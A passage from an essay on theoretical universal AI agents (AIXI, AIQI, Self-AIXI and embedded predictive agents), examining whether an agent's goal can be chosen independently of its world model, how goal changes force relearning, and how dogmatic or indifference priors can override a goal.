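The copying function is also trivially independent of the world model. $A$'s actions have the highest possible utility in every environment, so the maximiser's beliefs don't affect what it does.

### Goals computed from beliefs

The universal prior depends only on program lengths, so a designer can fix AIXI's initial beliefs before choosing its goal. The designer of a knowledge seeker can also fix the prior first, but doing so determines the value of every history. In the two-lever problem, suppose that the agent's first pull of R prints a 1. This is worth 2 bits to a Shannon agent that gave environment B a prior of 1/4, and 10 bits to one that gave it a prior of 1/1024. A reward maximiser gets a reward of 1 with either prior, so its prior affects how likely it thinks an outcome is but not how good the outcome would be.

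One could separate the goal from the world model by calculating the surprise of every history under one prior, storing the results as a fixed utility function, and then giving the agent a new prior. Suppose the old prior assigns B a probability of 1/1024 and the new one assigns it 3/4. The agent then expects about $\tfrac34\cdot 10=7.5$ units of utility from its first pull of R, although the expected surprise under its new prior is only 0.811 bits. It is no longer a knowledge seeker, because it seeks whatever would have surprised an agent with the old prior.

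The KL agent's goal can change even when its predictions don't. Splitting A and B into deterministic environments didn't change the mixture's predictions, but it made lever L worth one bit per pull.

Once an agent starts to act, its beliefs depend on its goal, even if it has an ordinary utility function. If the prior on B is low and the agent's life is short, an agent that wants 1s keeps pulling L and never changes its beliefs about A and B, while one that wants 0s pulls R immediately and learns which environment it is in.

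### An agent that predicts its returns

AIXI's planner accepts any utility function because it works from predictions of percepts, and these predictions don't depend on what the agent values. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a universal agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), that directly predicts its return instead of percepts. The return is the discounted total of the agent's rewards over the next $H$ steps.

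For each available action, AIQI assigns probabilities to the possible returns, rounded down to one of $M$ levels, and calculates the average. It takes the action with the highest average, except that with a small probability it picks one at random. It learns by Bayes' rule, using a mixture of return predictors in place of AIXI's mixture of environments. The agent can calculate the return from a step only after $H$ steps, so Kim and Lee insert returns into the history at wider intervals and use a separate predictor for each starting point.

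AIQI's shortfall from the optimal value provably falls below any limit the designer sets and stays there. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted shortfall of 0.1, it is enough for AIQI to predict the next 66 rewards, distinguish 1,000 levels of return, insert returns every 104 steps and choose an action at random once in 1,000 steps. An agent can therefore do well in general environments without an explicit world model, and the question of whether its goal can be chosen independently of that model then does not apply.

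The proof assumes that the list of return predictors includes the correct one. The correct predictor depends on the rewards and on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on AIQI's predictions. Kim and Lee handle this circularity with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. AIXI with a separate utility function only needs its list of environments to include the true one, whatever its goal.

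Changing AIQI's goal partway through its life requires more than a new reward formula. The designer can recalculate all the past returns if the agent has kept its history and the new rewards depend only on actions and percepts. But these returns still measure how well each action turned out when the old behaviour followed it.

Suppose the agent repeatedly enters one of two rooms and then either presses a button or waits. Under the new goal, room A is worth 0.4 whatever the agent does there, and room B is worth 1 if it presses the button and 0 if it waits. Under the old goal, the agent pressed the button only by chance, 1 per cent of the time. Room B's value based on the recalculated returns is therefore about 0.01, so AIQI enters room A. If AIXI knew what the button does, it would switch to room B immediately.

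AIQI can recover because it still enters room B by chance in 1 per cent of rounds. Once there, it correctly predicts that pressing the button brings reward, and presses it. If its predictor averaged the returns from these new visits with those from 1,000 earlier ones, room B would look better than room A after about 660 new visits, which would take about 66,000 rounds. A universal predictor might detect the change much sooner.

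Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI can fail permanently if some other policy generates the history forever. It then keeps valuing each action as if that policy would choose all later actions. AIXI learns to act optimally from such a history if any agent can. After a change of goal, however, AIQI generates its own history. It takes every action with positive probability, so it could have produced the earlier history itself. The convergence theorem therefore still applies if the list includes the correct predictor for the new rewards, but the theorem does not bound how long convergence takes.

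### Agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI, the agent in Hayashi and Takahashi's argument about empowerment, does keep a world model. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define it with a second mixture, $\zeta$, over policies it might itself be following, alongside the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments. The agent updates $\zeta$ by observing its own actions, and chooses

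$$\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected value of taking action $a$ now if $\zeta$ then determines every later action. The chosen action is at least as good as the behaviour that $\zeta$ predicts, so the agent improves slightly on its predicted behaviour, learns to predict the improvement, and improves again. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is similar, since people make plans without knowing what strategy they will ultimately follow.

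Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. They assume, roughly, that a single unusual action never leaves the agent much further from optimal than its usual action would. Kim and Lee remove this assumption by adding random exploration, which causes a small permanent shortfall in performance. In Catt and colleagues' experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

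A designer who changes Self-AIXI's goal can keep $\xi$, but $\zeta$ describes an agent with the old goal. In the example with two rooms, $\zeta$ predicts that the agent won't press the button, so the agent enters room A. The original Self-AIXI doesn't explore at random, so it may never enter room B and find out that it would now press the button.

Because $\xi$ and $\zeta$ are separate, Self-AIXI learns nothing about its environment from its own actions until a percept arrives. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this separation. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, each containing both the agent and its surroundings.

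For example, suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. One of them assigns a probability of 40 per cent to both cooperating, 40 per cent to both defecting, and 10 per cent to each of the mixed outcomes. It therefore starts out thinking the other agent is 50 per cent likely to cooperate. Cooperating itself would raise this to 80 per cent, and defecting would lower it to 20 per cent. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. An agent that defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. The expected payoff is then 2.4 for cooperating and 1.8 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. If it didn't treat its own action as evidence, the expected payoffs would be 1.5 and 3, and it would defect.

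The preference for short programs creates this link between the agent and its environment. A universe in which two agents run the same code has a shorter description than one in which they run different code. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior over universes always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment.

Now suppose somebody changes the agent's goal to minimizing the other agent's payoff. The agent defects, and takes its own defection as evidence that the other agent will probably defect too. Its prediction about the other agent has changed, although the other agent is the same as before. To prevent this, the agent's hypotheses would have to include the change to its goal.

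| Agent | What it learns to predict | What a change of goal requires |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts | A new utility function |
| AIQI | Its own returns | New past returns, then relearning as its behaviour changes |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and, separately, its own actions | A new utility function and a new model of its own behaviour |
| Meulemans and colleagues' agents | Percepts and its own actions together | The same, and a correction to what its actions imply about others |

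### Priors that override the goal

Even with AIXI's separate planner, the agent's beliefs can prevent its goal from having the expected effect. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this with what they call a dogmatic prior. Choose any computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent does anything else. The agent's new mixture is

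$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This mixture gives every computable environment some weight, so it counts as universal. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent's probability for $\nu$ is about 0.99 once it has begun to receive percepts. It stays there while the agent follows $\pi$, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ then make the same predictions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, departing from $\pi$ earns at most 0.0099 per step on average. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than 0.01.

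If $\pi$ is "always pull L", the agent gets a reward of 0.5 per pull and never tries R, no matter how long its lifetime is. Leike and Hutter also consider a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If $\pi$ predicts only every third bit correctly, AIXI does the same and gets less reward than it would by guessing at random. If the agent's lifetime is finite, then for every policy there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one.

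The goal still matters, because a dogmatic prior makes an agent follow $\pi$ only if the agent has the goal the prior was designed for. Under the same prior, an agent that wanted as little reward as possible would deviate from $\pi$ at its first step, because it would expect a reward of 0 forever after.

Suppose an agent has two actions and lives for $m$ steps. Under Leike and Hutter's indifference prior, every program on the chosen universal machine begins with $m$ extra bits, which determine at which steps the environment swaps the two actions. All patterns of swaps are equally likely, so the agent expects the same percepts whatever it does. Any goal that concerns only percepts therefore leaves it indifferent between all policies. Dewey's copying function would still determine its actions, because that function doesn't depend on their effects.

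One reply is that nobody would choose such a prior, and Leike and Hutter call the machines that define both priors unnatural. The indifference prior needs a programming language in which no program is shorter than the agent's lifetime. In an ordinary language, an environment that punishes every departure from $\pi$ needs extra code to describe $\pi$ and the punishment. An environment that rewards every departure takes about as much code, so the agent has no obvious reason to expect punishment rather than reward.

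But this reply relies on an intuitive idea of an ordinary language. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define a natural universal machine by how easily such machines simulate one another, but the probability distribution this required doesn't exist. Another idea is to require that a machine and some reference machine can each run the other's programs with little extra code. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs, but the ordinary machine needs a full description of $\pi$ to run the dogmatic machine's programs. Someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

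A predictor that only observes is much less vulnerable to a bad prior than AIXI is. Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the standard response to worries about the choice of prior is that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. Such a predictor receives the data whatever its prior, whereas AIXI may never try the actions that would correct a bad one.

A prior can also change what an agent does without being contrived. In the two-lever problem, a low prior on B was enough to keep a short-lived reward maximiser from ever trying R. Leike and Hutter point out that extra exploration, as in BayesExp, removes the long-run dependence on the prior, but also makes the agent take actions it considers very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous.

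### Form, meaning and behaviour

The goal remains independent of the world model mainly in form. A designer can combine any continuous utility function with any prior and get a well-defined agent with an optimal policy, once they decide how to value histories that end. This choice matters because subtracting a constant from every reward could make an agent prefer death. For AIQI and the self-predicting agents, the designer can also choose the goal freely at the start, but changing it later requires some relearning.

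A goal's meaning is independent of the world model if the goal still refers to the same things when the model changes. This is true of goals about actions and percepts, except for knowledge seeking, where a new prior changes the value of each history. It isn't true of goals about diamonds or a person's health, which need something like de Blanc's mapping between the old model and the new one.

Values may also depend on concepts. A state space is the set of possibilities that an agent distinguishes. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz shows that one can in principle derive a state space from explicit values and expectations by asking which distinctions are worth representing. Someone who cares only about staying dry, for instance, needs to distinguish types of cloud only if that helps to predict rain. But Aronowitz argues that this derivation makes assumptions about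 the origin and significance of state spaces that don't hold for people. People value things partly on the basis of their state space, which doesn't merely reflect what they already value. If so, a person can't settle what matters before choosing the concepts to describe it.

Behaviour shouldn't be completely independent of the world model, because agents with different evidence should often act differently. It is more reasonable to require that the prior's influence fade as evidence accumulates. Leike and Hutter mention that the Bayesian agent meets this requirement in one class of environments, where the latest percept contains everything relevant and the agent can always recover from its mistakes, provided its horizon grows without limit. AIXI has no such guarantee in the class of all computable environments, and two agents with the same goal but different universal priors may behave differently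 forever.
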